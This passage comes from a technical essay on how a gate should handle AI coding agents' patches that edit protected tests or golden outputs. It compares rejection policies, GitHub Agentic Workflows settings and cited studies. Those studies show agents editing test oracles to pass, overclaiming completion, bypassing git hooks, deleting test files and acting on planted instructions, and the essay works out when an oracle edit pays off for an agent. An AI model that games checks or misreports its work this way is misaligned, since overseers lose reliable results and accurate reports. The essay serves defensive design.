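Any background processes and altered packages in the agent's environment don't carry over when the checks start from clean copies. But this method, like that of Yang and colleagues, replaces only the files that belong to the held-out tests. A changed `runner.ini` would come in with the rest of the agent's patch, so the gate still has to check which paths the patch changes.

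### What isolation costs

Hidden tests give the agent no feedback, and they may also require details that the written task leaves open. Wang and colleagues compared tests inherited from real projects with the written tasks and revised the tests for 88 of the 120 tasks. In 87, they relaxed requirements that the task did not state, such as the exact wording of an error message. In 16, they removed tests for features that nobody had requested.

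In *CORAL* (2026), several agents search for solutions to open-ended problems. They can submit solutions and see their scores, but they cannot read or change the grader. The scores still reveal some information, and METR found a model using intermediate submissions to uncover a hidden test suite. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this risk.

An ordinary project can usually let the agent run its own copy of the visible tests freely. The gate then runs an unmodified copy, along with any held-out tests, in a separate environment. If the agent changes its own copy, the results it sees may be misleading, but the gate's verdict is unaffected.

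Separate environments also take work to set up. In Harbor, the verifier gets only the copied files, so it can't inspect a running process, and the task has to save everything the verifier needs to a listed path. This suits the invoicing library, which needs only one source file, better than a task such as repairing a live database server. Houlamy and colleagues could not convert 22 tasks, mostly because the result depended on something copied files can't capture, such as a live service, or because the program had to reach a certain speed. AI agents did the conversions, at a median cost of about $10 per task.

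The extra time comes from starting a second environment, rebuilding the program and running the tests again. Installing the verifier's packages in advance saves some of that time and, according to Harbor, avoids unreliable installations. Repeated evaluations contributed to the delay that Atinafu and Cohen measured. If the separate verifier runs only once per patch, after the agent has finished, it delays the final decision but doesn't slow the agent's editing loop.

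Many projects already have most of a separate verifier in their continuous-integration server, which provides a fresh environment that the agent can't write to directly. The project still has to make the server take `checks.yml`, the tests and the golden outputs from the existing version of the project, and take only the permitted source files from the patch.

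## Why reject a mixed patch whole instead of removing the forbidden edits?

Removing the forbidden edits leaves a program that the agent neither proposed nor tested. The gate can test that program itself, and for a single patch this often gives the right verdict. But the original tests may not show that the removal broke something, and an agent that loses nothing by including a forbidden edit has a reason to include one every time. Rejecting the whole patch avoids both problems, but it also rejects good work, and could reject a lot of it in projects where agents routinely update tests.

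### Five ways to handle a mixed patch

A mixed patch edits both permitted source files and the oracle. The agent tested its source edits against the oracle it had altered, and a pass there doesn't show that they pass against the original oracle, which is the result the gate needs. If the oracle edits change only one expected value, passes from unrelated tests are still some evidence, but the gate would have to work out which tests are unrelated. After a change to a shared helper or the runner's settings, there may be no unrelated tests.

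Suppose an agent working on the invoicing library adds useful validation to `invoice.py` that refuses orders with a negative quantity. Instead of fixing the rounding bug, it changes the golden total from 64.47 to 64.46. All the tests now pass. Here S is the validation and T is the new total.

| Response | What the gate does | Result for this patch |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Merges S and T | The validation enters the project together with a wrong golden total |
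| Strip and merge | Removes T and merges S without another test run | The validation enters the project, where the invoice test fails although the agent reported a pass |
| Strip and retest | Removes T, runs the original tests on S, and merges S if they pass | The invoice test fails, so nothing enters the project |
| Reject whole | Refuses S and T without running any tests | Nothing enters the project, and the agent can resubmit the validation |
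| Send to a person | Holds the patch for a reviewer | The reviewer can take the validation and refuse the new total |

Stripping the forbidden edits and merging the rest keeps the right total, but it relies on a test result that no longer applies. The invoice test passed only because of an edit that the gate removed.

Rejecting the whole patch keeps the unfixed program out, as does removing the forbidden edits and retesting, if done correctly. Whole rejection takes less computation because the gate only compares paths, while a retest runs the full suite. Neither gets the validation into the project straight away. A clean patch containing only the validation would also fail a gate that requires every test to pass, because the rounding bug would still be there. A gate that ignores tests that were already failing would accept that patch.

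Only a reviewer can decide that the validation is good and the new total is wrong. But reviewing takes time, and the reviewer has to notice a one-digit change in what may be a long patch.

### When the source edits depend on the forbidden ones

Stripping can also damage an honest patch. Suppose another agent fixes the rounding bug and adds a limit on the number of items in an order. Its new code in `invoice.py` reads the limit from `pyproject.toml`, where the agent sets it to 1,000, and applies no limit if the setting is missing. The gate protects `pyproject.toml` because that file also holds the pytest options, so stripping the patch would remove the new setting and, with it, the limit.

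If the gate strips the setting and retests, the remaining program rounds correctly, but its quantity check never rejects anything. The sample order has only three items, so the original tests pass and the gate merges the program. The project now has no quantity limit instead of the 1,000 the agent proposed. The agent wrote the pull request description for the complete patch, so it still describes a limit.

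Nobody proposed this program. A test with a very large order would expose the fault, but the original tests predate the new feature and are unlikely to cover it. The same thing can happen whenever a source file depends on something in a protected file, such as a new package, a build option or a changed helper.

When the gate rejects the whole patch, it never creates a version containing only the permitted edits. Once the agent learns that it may not change `pyproject.toml`, it can define the limit in `invoice.py` or ask a maintainer to add the setting. Either way, it can test the version it submits.

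### What an agent gains by adding an oracle edit

A simple calculation shows how the gate's response can encourage or discourage oracle edits. Let q be the chance that the agent's source edits pass the original tests, and e the chance that the gate misses an oracle edit, for example because nobody listed the file. Take q = 0.30 and e = 0.05. Both numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on four assumptions:

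- An oracle edit that the gate misses guarantees a pass.
- The source edits are equally good with or without the oracle edit.
- The gate is equally likely to miss the oracle edit whether the source edits are right or wrong.
- The agent gets one submission.

A clean patch passes with probability q = 0.30. Under strip-and-retest, a mixed patch passes if the gate misses the oracle edit, or if the gate removes it and the source edits then pass honestly:

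e + (1 − e)q = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335

Under whole rejection, a mixed patch passes only if the gate misses the oracle edit, which has probability e = 0.05.

So under strip-and-retest, adding an oracle edit raises the chance of passing by e(1 − q), or 3.5 percentage points here. The gain is small, but it can never be negative, so an agent that maximizes only its chance of passing should always add one. Under whole rejection, the same edit lowers the chance by q − e, or 25 percentage points.

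| Chance that the source edits pass honestly (q) | Clean patch | Mixed patch, strip and retest | Mixed patch, whole rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Whole rejection discourages an oracle edit only when q is greater than e. An agent with no honest way to pass loses nothing by trying such an edit, so even a 5% chance of success makes it worthwhile. For impossible tasks, a way to stop and ask for help is probably more useful than a stricter gate.

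The same calculation also gives an argument against whole rejection. Out of 1,000 mixed patches with the same q and e, the gate misses the oracle edit in 50, and 35 of those have source edits that would have failed the original tests. Both policies let these 35 undeserved passes through. But strip-and-retest also accepts 285 patches whose source edits pass the original tests, and whole rejection refuses them all. If the number of mixed patches were fixed, strip-and-retest would clearly be better on this measure. Whole rejection can only do better if it leads agents to send fewer mixed patches. If all 1,000 patches were clean, the gate would accept 300, with no undeserved passes.

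The incentive therefore matters only if the agent responds to the outcome. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to get patches accepted would respond, and one that reads the rejection and tries again in the same session might. A search program responds by keeping whichever version passes. A model that submits one patch, stops and never trains on the result does not respond. The reason to reject that model's patch whole is that removing only the forbidden edits could leave an unintended change, which would then be merged.

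If the agent can submit more than once, whole rejection deters mixed patches only when a rejected patch counts against the submission limit. Suppose the agent has two attempts and makes new source edits for each. A clean patch has a 0.30 chance of passing, and a mixed patch has a 0.05 chance. Two clean patches give the agent a 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 chance of at least one pass. If it submits a mixed patch first and a rejection uses up an attempt, its chance falls to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335. If a rejection doesn't use up an attempt, the agent can still submit two clean patches afterwards, and its chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.51, or about 0.53.

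### All changes or none

Whole rejection requires the gate to treat a patch as atomic, meaning that either all its changes take effect or none do. Without this, a gate that copied files one at a time and stopped at the first forbidden one could leave half a patch in the project. A gate can keep a patch atomic as follows:

1. Record the exact patch and the revision of the project to which it applies.
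2. Compare every old and new path in the patch with the list of protected paths. If the patch touches any of them, reject it before applying anything or running its code.
3. Apply the complete patch to a clean copy of the recorded revision. If any part doesn't fit, reject the patch.
4. Run the original tests on the result.
5. Merge exactly the version that passed. If the project has changed in the meantime, return to step 3 with the new revision.

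The last step is necessary because the agent's patch combined with a colleague's newer changes is another program that nobody has tested.

Git already rejects patches whole in step 3. A Git patch consists of hunks, which are blocks of changed lines with some of the surrounding text. By default, `git apply` applies none of the patch if any hunk doesn't fit the current files. The Git manual gives atomicity as the reason. The `--reject` option applies the hunks that fit and sets the others aside, so the gate shouldn't use it.

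This default doesn't replace the path check. Git rejects hunks that don't apply, but a change from 64.47 to 64.46 applies cleanly, so the gate has to detect that the patch isn't allowed to change that file.

It also has to explain the refusal. For the patch with the input validation, a useful message would be:

> The gate rejected this patch because it changes `golden_invoice.txt`, a protected path. It applied none of your changes and ran no tests, so the rejection does not mean your edits to `invoice.py` are wrong. You can resubmit those edits without the change to the golden file. If you think the golden total is wrong, stop and explain why.

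The rejection message should list every forbidden path at once, or the agent will discover them one submission at a time. It should also make clear that no tests ran, so the agent doesn't mistake the rejection for a test failure, and suggest an acceptable next step. Instructions for switching off the protection belong in the maintainers' documentation.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows handles protected files

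GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, offers most of these responses as settings. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, its designers assume that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't, so the agent can only stage its changes while it runs. The system examines them after the agent exits.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes the main division: the agent requests an action, and a separate job with its own permissions carries it out. The agent needs no write permission for the repository. For a code change, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives these steps:

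1. The system exports everything the agent has committed since it started as a patch.
2. A separate job, which does have write permission, checks out the repository and fetches the latest version of the target branch.
3. The job applies the patch to a new branch. If other people's changes conflict with it, the job applies the patch to the revision from which the agent started, and leaves the conflicts for a person to resolve.
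4. The job pushes the branch and opens a pull request.

Projects can now choose the export format. The default is a Git bundle, which also preserves merges and each commit's author, but a plain patch is still an option.

#### Policies and the current default

The `protected-files` setting determines what happens when the agent's changes include a protected file. It has four possible values.

| Policy | What happens | Equivalent response |
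|---|---|---|
| `blocked` | The operation fails with an error | Reject whole |
| `fallback-to-issue` | The system opens an issue instead of a pull request, so that a person can review the changes first | Send to a person |
| `request-review` | The system opens the pull request with a caution at the top and submits a review that requests changes | Send to a person |
| `allowed` | The policy imposes no restriction | Accept |

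The current default for new pull requests is `request-review`, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*. The 25 May 2026 version of *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* still gives `blocked` as the default and doesn't list `request-review`. Anyone who set up a workflow from the older page and expects the whole patch to be rejected should therefore set `blocked` explicitly.

Under `request-review`, the system also requires an independent review and does not merge the patch automatically, even if the project has enabled automatic merging. This is weaker than rejecting the whole patch, because the forbidden edit reaches a branch and a reviewer can approve it by mistake. It is still much stronger than a warning in a log, because someone has to approve the change before it can be merged.

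According to GitHub's reference for `fallback-to-issue`, the system pushes the branch before opening the issue, but according to a passage in the May documentation, it skips the push. Either way, there is no pull request until a person decides to create one.

If a workflow computes its policy when it runs and the result isn't a recognised value, the system treats it as `blocked`. The system therefore fails closed, because a spelling mistake makes the rule stricter.

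#### What the default set covers

The protected set includes package manifests and lock files for many languages, such as `package.json` and `pyproject.toml`. It also includes instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, the `CODEOWNERS` file that assigns reviewers, and common documents such as `README.md`. Every top-level folder whose name starts with a dot is protected too, including `.github`, where GitHub keeps workflow files, and any that an agent creates.

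The set leaves out ordinary tests and golden outputs. In the invoicing library, it would cover `checks.yml` in its usual place under `.github`, but not `test_invoice.py`, `golden_invoice.txt` or `runner.ini`. With the default settings, the patch that adds validation and changes the total to 64.46 would become an ordinary pull request with no caution about the golden file. The pull request would be a draft, and automatic merging is off by default, so a person would still have to merge it.

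GitHub says the set is meant to protect against a different danger, supply chain attacks, in which an agent alters dependencies, automation or agent instructions, perhaps because of a prompt injection. The set also covers several files that legitimate patches often change, including `README.md` and every package manifest. Rejecting every patch that touched one of these files would block a lot of ordinary work, which may be why GitHub moved to a softer default.

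#### Allowing files and leaving files out

The object form of `protected-files` lets a project remove entries from the set but not add them. To protect golden outputs, a project can use `allowed-files`, an allow-list that every file in the patch must match. A patch has to pass both checks, so if the allow-list contains only `invoice.py`, the system refuses any change to the golden invoice, whichever policy the project has chosen for protected files.

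A third setting, `excluded-files`, strips matching files when the system packages the agent's changes, so they never appear in the resulting commit. GitHub intends this for files that the agent must not commit, such as generated output and lock files. A related option leaves out compiled workflow files and adds a reminder to the pull request to regenerate them. Stripping is reasonable there because the project can rebuild the missing files from the ones that remain.

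Listing `golden_invoice.txt` under `excluded-files` would be a mistake, even though it would keep 64.46 out of the commit. Excluded files are exempt from both `allowed-files` and `protected-files`, so the edit would trigger neither check. Validation would then proceed without the altered total that made the agent's tests pass.

A fresh test run would then be essential, but pull requests from this system don't start the project's automatic checks unless the project configures a trigger. If it uses `excluded-files` without a trigger, and nobody runs the tests by hand, the result is strip-and-merge, where the remaining edits are merged without a new test run.

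A project that prefers human review for golden outputs can use a separate GitHub feature. *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (GitHub, 2025) describes rules that require a set number of approvals from a named team before anyone can merge changes to chosen files. The invoicing library could require someone who knows the tax rules to approve any change to `golden_invoice.txt`. GitHub applies the rule at merge time, so it doesn't depend on the agent's settings.

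#### Errors and incomplete runs

When `blocked` stops a patch, the system reports the failed operation and the protected files involved, and includes a configuration snippet for switching to `fallback-to-issue`. The snippet is useful to a maintainer, who is the likely reader because the agent has already exited. An agent that later picks up the failure report would need to be told to resubmit only the permitted changes. To follow the snippet, it would have to edit a workflow in `.github`, which is itself protected.

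Because the agent has exited, it also can't respond to the rejection in the same session. Rejecting the whole patch here keeps it out, but the rejection can influence the agent's later behaviour only if someone starts another session with the failure report or uses the outcome for training.

If the code change fails, the system cancels the remaining actions that don't push code, so it doesn't post a comment announcing a fix that was never delivered. But GitHub doesn't promise to undo actions that have already succeeded, so the whole session may not be atomic even if the patch is. An agent's announcement should therefore depend explicitly on the pull request having been created, and the system supports this dependency.

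### What whole rejection costs

The most obvious objection is that whole rejection throws away good work. If a patch correctly changes 30 source files and also touches one golden output, refusing all of it seems out of proportion. Removing the forbidden edit and rerunning the tests might get the 30 good changes accepted within minutes, while whole rejection requires another submission and perhaps another agent session.

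Rejecting mixed patches whole could block a lot of harmless work in ordinary projects. A gate that did this and protected every test file would have refused about half of the source-changing pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues studied, most of them presumably harmless. Teams would probably not tolerate that for long. Whole rejection is practical only if the agent has somewhere to add its own tests, so that the gate refuses only changes to the trusted tests.

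The gate can also reduce the loss by saving the rejected patch and preparing a version without the forbidden edits. It shouldn't merge that version, but it can return it to the agent, which then checks whether the program still makes sense, runs the tests again and submits it as a new patch. In the example with the quantity limit, the agent could notice that the limit had disappeared. This takes one more round, but the agent doesn't have to write the source changes again.

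Another objection is that many forbidden edits are accidents. A code formatter may tidy every file in the project, including the tests, or an editor may change the line endings in a golden output. The agent may not detect that a protected file has changed. Rejecting its patch then wastes an attempt and does little to teach it not to cheat.

Most accidents of this kind are easy to prevent. The project can configure the formatter to skip protected paths and make those files read-only in the agent's workspace, so accidental writes fail at once. The agent can also compare its changed paths with the list before submitting. This preview should normally carry no penalty, but during training it would show a cheating agent whether the gate had detected its oracle edit. The agent could then keep the edit if it was undetected and remove it otherwise, which would bring its chance of passing back to 0.335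 in the calculation above.

The gate could instead ignore harmless formatting changes, but it would need reliable rules for what counts as harmless. An extra space has no effect in most test code, but in a golden invoice it may be the difference the test is supposed to detect.

Rejecting a mixed patch whole is hardest to defend when a feature legitimately changes the expected result. If the maintainers want the tax on its own line, `invoice.py` and `golden_invoice.txt` have to change together. If the source change is submitted first, the new program fails the invoice test, and if the golden invoice is submitted first, the old program fails it. Removing the edit to the golden invoice doesn't help either, because the correct new program would then be tested against the original invoice and fail. Such a patch has to go to a person or through a separate route for changes to the oracle.

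### Why benchmarks can restore the tests

Benchmarks often restore the original tests and score whatever remains, which an ordinary gate should avoid. Yang and colleagues, for example, restore the original tests before installing their held-out tests. This is reasonable because a benchmark only measures whether the source edits solve the task and then discards the project. Nobody has to maintain the remaining program or rely on the agent's description of it.

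Rejecting patches whole would also distort some benchmark results. Many agents add or update tests as part of normal work, and a benchmark that scored those patches zero would partly measure how well agents follow a rule about which files to edit. In *EvilGenie*, for example, Gemini CLI's correct programs would have scored zero wherever it had also changed the testing script. A benchmark can instead score the program and report the forbidden edit separately.

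The answer changes when developers train a model on the benchmark's score. If the benchmark silently removes oracle edits and rewards the source edits as usual (the strip-and-retest case in the calculation), the model loses nothing by attempting oracle edits and gains whenever one gets through. A training environment could withhold the reward for a mixed patch, provided its instructions clearly prohibit such patches and the agent has a legitimate way to report a faulty test.

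The experiments by Zhong and colleagues and by Atinafu and Cohen don't show which policy works better, because neither tests refusing the whole patch. Both compare scores obtained using the agent's altered files with scores obtained using the originals, which is close to comparing acceptance with strip-and-retest. A direct comparison would give the same agents the same tasks under both policies, allow repeated submissions, and count how many mixed patches they send, how many wrong programs get through and how much correct work the gate refuses.

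## Why should the gate not rely on the agent's own refusal?

The same model writes the patch and decides whether to refuse, in the same session. If the agent has misunderstood which files it may change, it will probably repeat that mistake when it describes its patch. A refusal can stop some bad patches early, but the agent's word that a patch is fine can't replace a check of the files.

The agent's own veto is its check on a patch before submitting it. The agent either declines to submit because the patch touches a protected path, or reports that the patch is clean. In the invoicing library, an agent might notice that it has changed `golden_invoice.txt`, hold the patch back and explain why it thinks 64.47 is wrong. That avoids a wasted submission and gives the maintainers a reason that a list of changed paths can't provide.

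### What a clean report is worth

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes an agent that misread a rule and carried the mistake into its code, its tests and its report. Four coding agents worked on small programming tasks, with and without a one-page file of project rules. One rule said that any operation a client can retry must require an idempotency key, a label that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, applied this rule to operations where the task hadn't asked for it, and wrote its own tests to match. Those tests passed in all 36 steps that used the rules file. In 11 of those steps, the agent reported the task complete although its program failed more than half of the hidden tests.

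Nothing suggests that Codex CLI was hiding a failure. Dhuri calls its reading defensible, since the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. The 11 steps come from only four projects, where later steps inherited an early mistake, so they don't show how often this happens. Similarly, an agent that takes `golden_invoice.txt` for sample data may edit the file and then sincerely report that it changed no tests.

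*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Most of these claims may not concern the agent's actions, which are the facts a gate needs. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69% overstated what the work achieved, while only 3.8% misstated the agent's actions. An agent's claim that it edited only `invoice.py` is therefore probably more reliable than its claim that the rounding now works. But users notice a broken program more easily than an unmentioned edit, so the 3.8% may be too low.

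When agents misreport their work, they also seem to overstate it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such admissions, their true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%, but the result suggests that an agent's admission of a problem deserves more trust than its assurance that there is none.

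An agent can also report a check it never made. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59–96% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention what it had left unread. An agent's claim that it compared every changed file with the protected list could be wrong in the same way.

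Asking the agent to review its work in the same conversation doesn't help much. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate patches and other actions, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a fresh one. The models tended to be more lenient in the original conversation, and in one setting they were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. In a test of code correctness, the ratings ranked a correct patch above a faulty one about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, 92% when the model rated its patch in a later turn of the original conversation, and 89% when it rated the patch in the same reply that produced it.

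Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce this bias. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch didn't cause the bias, so it seems to depend on the conversation itself. A project that wants a model to review its own patch should start a new conversation and supply only the patch and the rules.

### The one-way rule

The agent's veto may add a rejection, but it may never remove one or cause the gate to skip a check. If G means that every check by the gate passes, and V means that the agent vetoes the patch, then:

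accept ⇔ G ∧ ¬V

| | Gate finds no forbidden change | Gate finds a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a clean patch | The gate goes on to run the tests | Reject |
| Agent vetoes its patch | Hold the patch and show the agent's reason to a maintainer | Reject |

An agent can break this rule indirectly. Many projects skip the test suite when a change affects only documentation. If the agent applies the "documentation only" label, it has decided which checks run. The gate should work out the label from the changed paths instead.

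The gate should also compute the list of changed paths itself, by comparing the trusted revision with the exact version it may merge. Even a careful agent's list can be wrong, because the agent may not know what a formatter changed, or may have lost track of an early edit when its software condensed a long conversation.

The list may also describe a different version of the project. In two sessions that Yang, He and colleagues studied, the agent had real evidence about the wrong version. In one, it reported that a fix was already in a pull request, but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed. In the other, it reported that production was healthy after a fix, but the health check had run on the previous version.

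The gate can still compare the agent's list with the files that changed. If the list includes only `invoice.py` but `tax.py` changed too, the gate can hold the patch for a person to review, even if both files are permitted. The mismatch suggests that the agent hasn't kept track of its changes.

### How many forbidden edits get through

Suppose 1,000 patches each contain a forbidden edit, and the agent fails to flag 10% of them while the gate misses 2% (both rates are invented).

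If a clean report lets a patch skip the gate, all 100 patches the agent fails to flag get through. The gate then checks only the 900 the agent already flagged, so it catches nothing new.

If both checks always run and either can reject, a patch gets through only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(agent misses, given that the gate misses)

If the gate and the agent miss forbidden edits independently, both miss 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 of them, or two patches in 1,000. If the agent misses everything the gate misses, that rises to 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, or 20 patches. So adding the agent's veto never lets through more forbidden edits than the gate alone, but it may not help at all.

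Partial overlap matters most if the second check is another language model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of models in a group of ten acting as judges. For two checks with miss rates a and g and correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is:

ag + ρ√(a(1 − a)g(1 − g)) = 0.002 + 0.21 × 0.042 ≈ 0.011

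That is 11 patches, over five times as many as there would be if the misses were independent. The 0.21 comes from other judging tasks, so it only indicates how quickly shared errors can reduce the benefit of a second opinion.

| Arrangement | Forbidden edits that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A clean report skips the gate | 100 |
| Gate alone | 20 |
| Both always run, misses independent | 2 |
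| Both always run, correlation of 0.21 | 11 |
| Both always run, agent misses all that the gate misses | 20 |

A program that compares paths doesn't misread instructions as a model might, but it can still miss the same changes as the agent if both use the same list. If nobody listed a shared test helper, the gate will accept a change to it, and an agent that checks only the listed paths will report a clean patch. The agent's refusal would be more useful if the agent also considered whether any of the changes could affect which checks run or what results count as passing.

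If the misses are independent, the agent would flag 18 of the 20 edits that the gate misses, and many of these would reveal a gap in the list. The agent's software can record these cases by sending vetoed patches to the gate, marked as withdrawn. The gate's log also helps estimate the agent's own miss rate, because it contains forbidden edits that the agent failed to flag.

Letting either the agent or the gate reject a patch also blocks more good work. If the agent wrongly rejects 3% of clean patches and the gate wrongly rejects 1%, together they block up to 4%.

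### Who enforces each control

Two questions help to compare the common controls: can the agent change the control's configuration, and does the control share the agent's errors?

| Control | Who enforces it | Can the agent change its configuration? | Does it share the agent's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The agent's own model | Usually, if the file is in the project | Yes |
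| Hooks | The agent's software | Sometimes, depending on its permissions | Not if the hook follows a fixed rule, but it sees only some edits |
| Second model as reviewer | Another model, or the same one in a new conversation | Depends on where the project keeps the reviewer's prompt | Partly |
| Repository rules | The code-hosting service | Not without administrator rights | Not when matching paths, but a human approver may rely on the agent's summary |
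| Gate in a separate job | A program on a server | Not if its code and path list come from outside the patch | Only where both use the same incomplete list |

#### Written instructions

The effect of an instruction depends on how each model interprets it. The rule about idempotency keys lowered Codex CLI's score on six of 12 projects, and its average pass rate on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents had the same rules and lost less than 2.5 percentage points.

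Dhuri also set up four boundaries that three of the agents were not supposed to cross, such as an address that would delete data. The rules file may have changed some behaviour at these boundaries. Without the file, the agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it had found in the project in all five of its runs on one task. With the file, it tried to use such a token in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. Because of an error in the run script, all the runs at three of the four boundaries, with and without rules, took place behind the gate, so the experiment can't show how often the rules alone would have prevented a crossing.

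#### Hooks

The agent's software enforces a hook, but the agent may be able to change the hook. Anthropic's guide to hooks in Claude Code says that users can change them by editing a settings file or asking Claude to do it. Claude usually needs permission for this, but the hook and the agent share a machine and often a user account. Phoenix notes that these hooks run only inside the agent's software, so an edit by a person or another tool doesn't trigger them.

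Git hooks that run on the developer's machine have a similar weakness. In *Claude Code* (2025), a developer describes adding one to stop the agent from committing broken code. The agent regularly bypassed it, and once, because the hook banned disabled tests, decided to remove the test files. The developer concluded that the agent needed a stronger barrier. This is one person's experience with an older model, but it shows why a hook the agent can skip is more like an instruction than a gate.

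The tool donttouch makes protected files read-only and locks its own configuration file too. According to donttouch's *How It Works*, users must run the unlock command from outside the project folder, which agents can't do because they work inside it. This stops an agent only if something else confines it to the folder. The same page calls written instructions to agents "soft enforcement", and donttouch uses them only as an extra layer.

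#### A second model

A reviewing model can judge things that a path rule can't, such as whether a changed assertion is weaker than the old one. captain-hook's *Test Integrity* gives a recipe for such a reviewer, which runs after the agent edits a Python test, compares the old and new text, and looks for signs of weakening, such as an assertion that now always succeeds. But it reviews only edits made with one tool, and the model is instructed to allow a change if unsure. Allowing uncertain changes may be sensible for a warning during the editing loop, but it means the reviewer fails open.

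A different reviewer may still make the same errors as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from another company. It also found more overlap among accurate models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors.

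Precise instructions can considerably improve a model reviewer. Yang, He and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the session records, and told it which kinds of false claim to look for. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they only asked whether the report contained any, and it raised proportionally fewer false alarms. The researchers warn that their own labels may share errors with the model. A model reviewer is a useful addition to a gate under the same one-way rule, but because it still misses some false claims, it shouldn't be able to overrule a path check.

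#### Repository rules and the separate job

Repository rules and a separate job, such as the one in GitHub Agentic Workflows, run outside the agent's session, but their protection still depends on what the agent's credentials allow. If the agent works under a maintainer's account, it may have the right to change the rules or approve its own pull request. The agent should have its own account, with permission to propose changes but not to approve them or edit the project's settings.

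### A test with no model in the loop

Instructions and restricted views work by influencing the agent, so they have no effect on a patch that reaches the project by another route. Bai and Cai (2026) tested this in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*. Their system, PatchOptic, manages structured data that several model-driven steps share. For each step, a policy specifies which fields the model may see, which it may change, and which existing fields a patch may read while the system applies it.

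The last rule is needed because a patch to structured data can contain a command such as "copy this field to that one". In one test case, the patch copied a secret deployment key into a public field. The step had permission to write to the public field, so checking only write permissions did not catch the problem.

Bai and Cai wrote nine fixed patches that read from hidden fields and submitted them to six configurations, without any model.

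| Configuration | Protection | Patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0 of 9 |
| Schema Only | Checks the structure of the output | 0 of 9 |
| View Only | Hides fields from the model | 0 of 9 |
| FSM + ACL | Checks the workflow stage and write permissions | 1 of 9 |
| Verify Only | Checks the whole patch against the policy | 9 of 9 |
| PatchOptic | Hides fields and checks the whole patch | 9 of 9 |

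View Only failed because there was no model to hide anything from. FSM + ACL rejected one patch, but through a different check. The last two configurations scored perfectly because only they enforce the rule that all nine patches broke. The test shows that the check for that rule works as designed and that the other protections don't replace it, but it doesn't measure how often agents write such patches.

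A result from Bai and Cai's runs with real models is more relevant to protected paths. It concerns patches that acted at the wrong stage or wrote outside their permitted area. With GPT-5-mini, the three configurations that didn't check for these violations accepted between 2.2 and 3.1 such patches per round of 46 cases, while the three that did, including FSM + ACL, accepted none. Simple write permissions were enough to stop forbidden writes and failed only on forbidden reads.

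PatchOptic handles structured data rather than source code, and Bai and Cai leave file edits to future work. Their verifier also relies on the policy's author to get the rules right, so it would enforce a mistaken rule. A path check on source code has a similar limitation with reads, since it can't detect that `invoice.py` now takes its answer from `golden_invoice.txt`.

### If agents become better behaved

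Some agents break such rules so rarely that a gate may seem unnecessary. Claude Code and Codex CLI each ran for 30 steps behind Dhuri's gate without making a forbidden request. Two models in Thaman's benchmark had no recorded exploits, and strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% in one of the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

These numbers are too small to justify removing the gate. Zero attempts in 30 steps is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. In one of Dhuri's 20 Codex CLI runs with a neutral file and no gate, the agent sent a token to an address named in a planted instruction, and in another it added a planted package. Even if only one patch in 1,000 contained a forbidden edit, a project that receives 200 agent patches a week would get about ten such edits a year.

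Good behaviour also doesn't prevent unintended mistakes. Codex CLI's failures with the rules file came from following a rule too strictly, and a more obedient model won't necessarily make fewer mistakes of this kind.

Better models weaken the case for expensive controls. If the gate's log shows very few forbidden edits over many months, a project might reasonably stop having a second model review every patch, or have people review fewer patches. But dropping the path comparison would save almost no time, and the project would lose the log that shows how the agent behaves.

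Such a record also applies only to the model that produced it. Dhuri had planned to test Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't specify a model when starting it, and the session logs later showed that GPT-6.1 Sol had done the work. A project that relies on its agent's good record could change models in the same way without noticing.

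## How can tests and golden outputs be changed when they are wrong?

Locking an oracle also preserves any mistakes in it, so a project needs a separate way to correct them. The agent stops work and files a request with evidence. If someone else approves the request, a trusted job makes the change and the agent starts again from the corrected oracle.

Suppose someone has fixed the rounding bug in the invoicing library, and a new law then raises the tax rate from 7.5% to 8%. The goods in the sample order still come to 59.97, but the tax is now 4.7976, and the total of 64.7676 rounds to 64.77. The golden invoice still has 64.47, so a program that follows the law fails the test, while one that uses the old rate passes.

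### Why more attempts don't help

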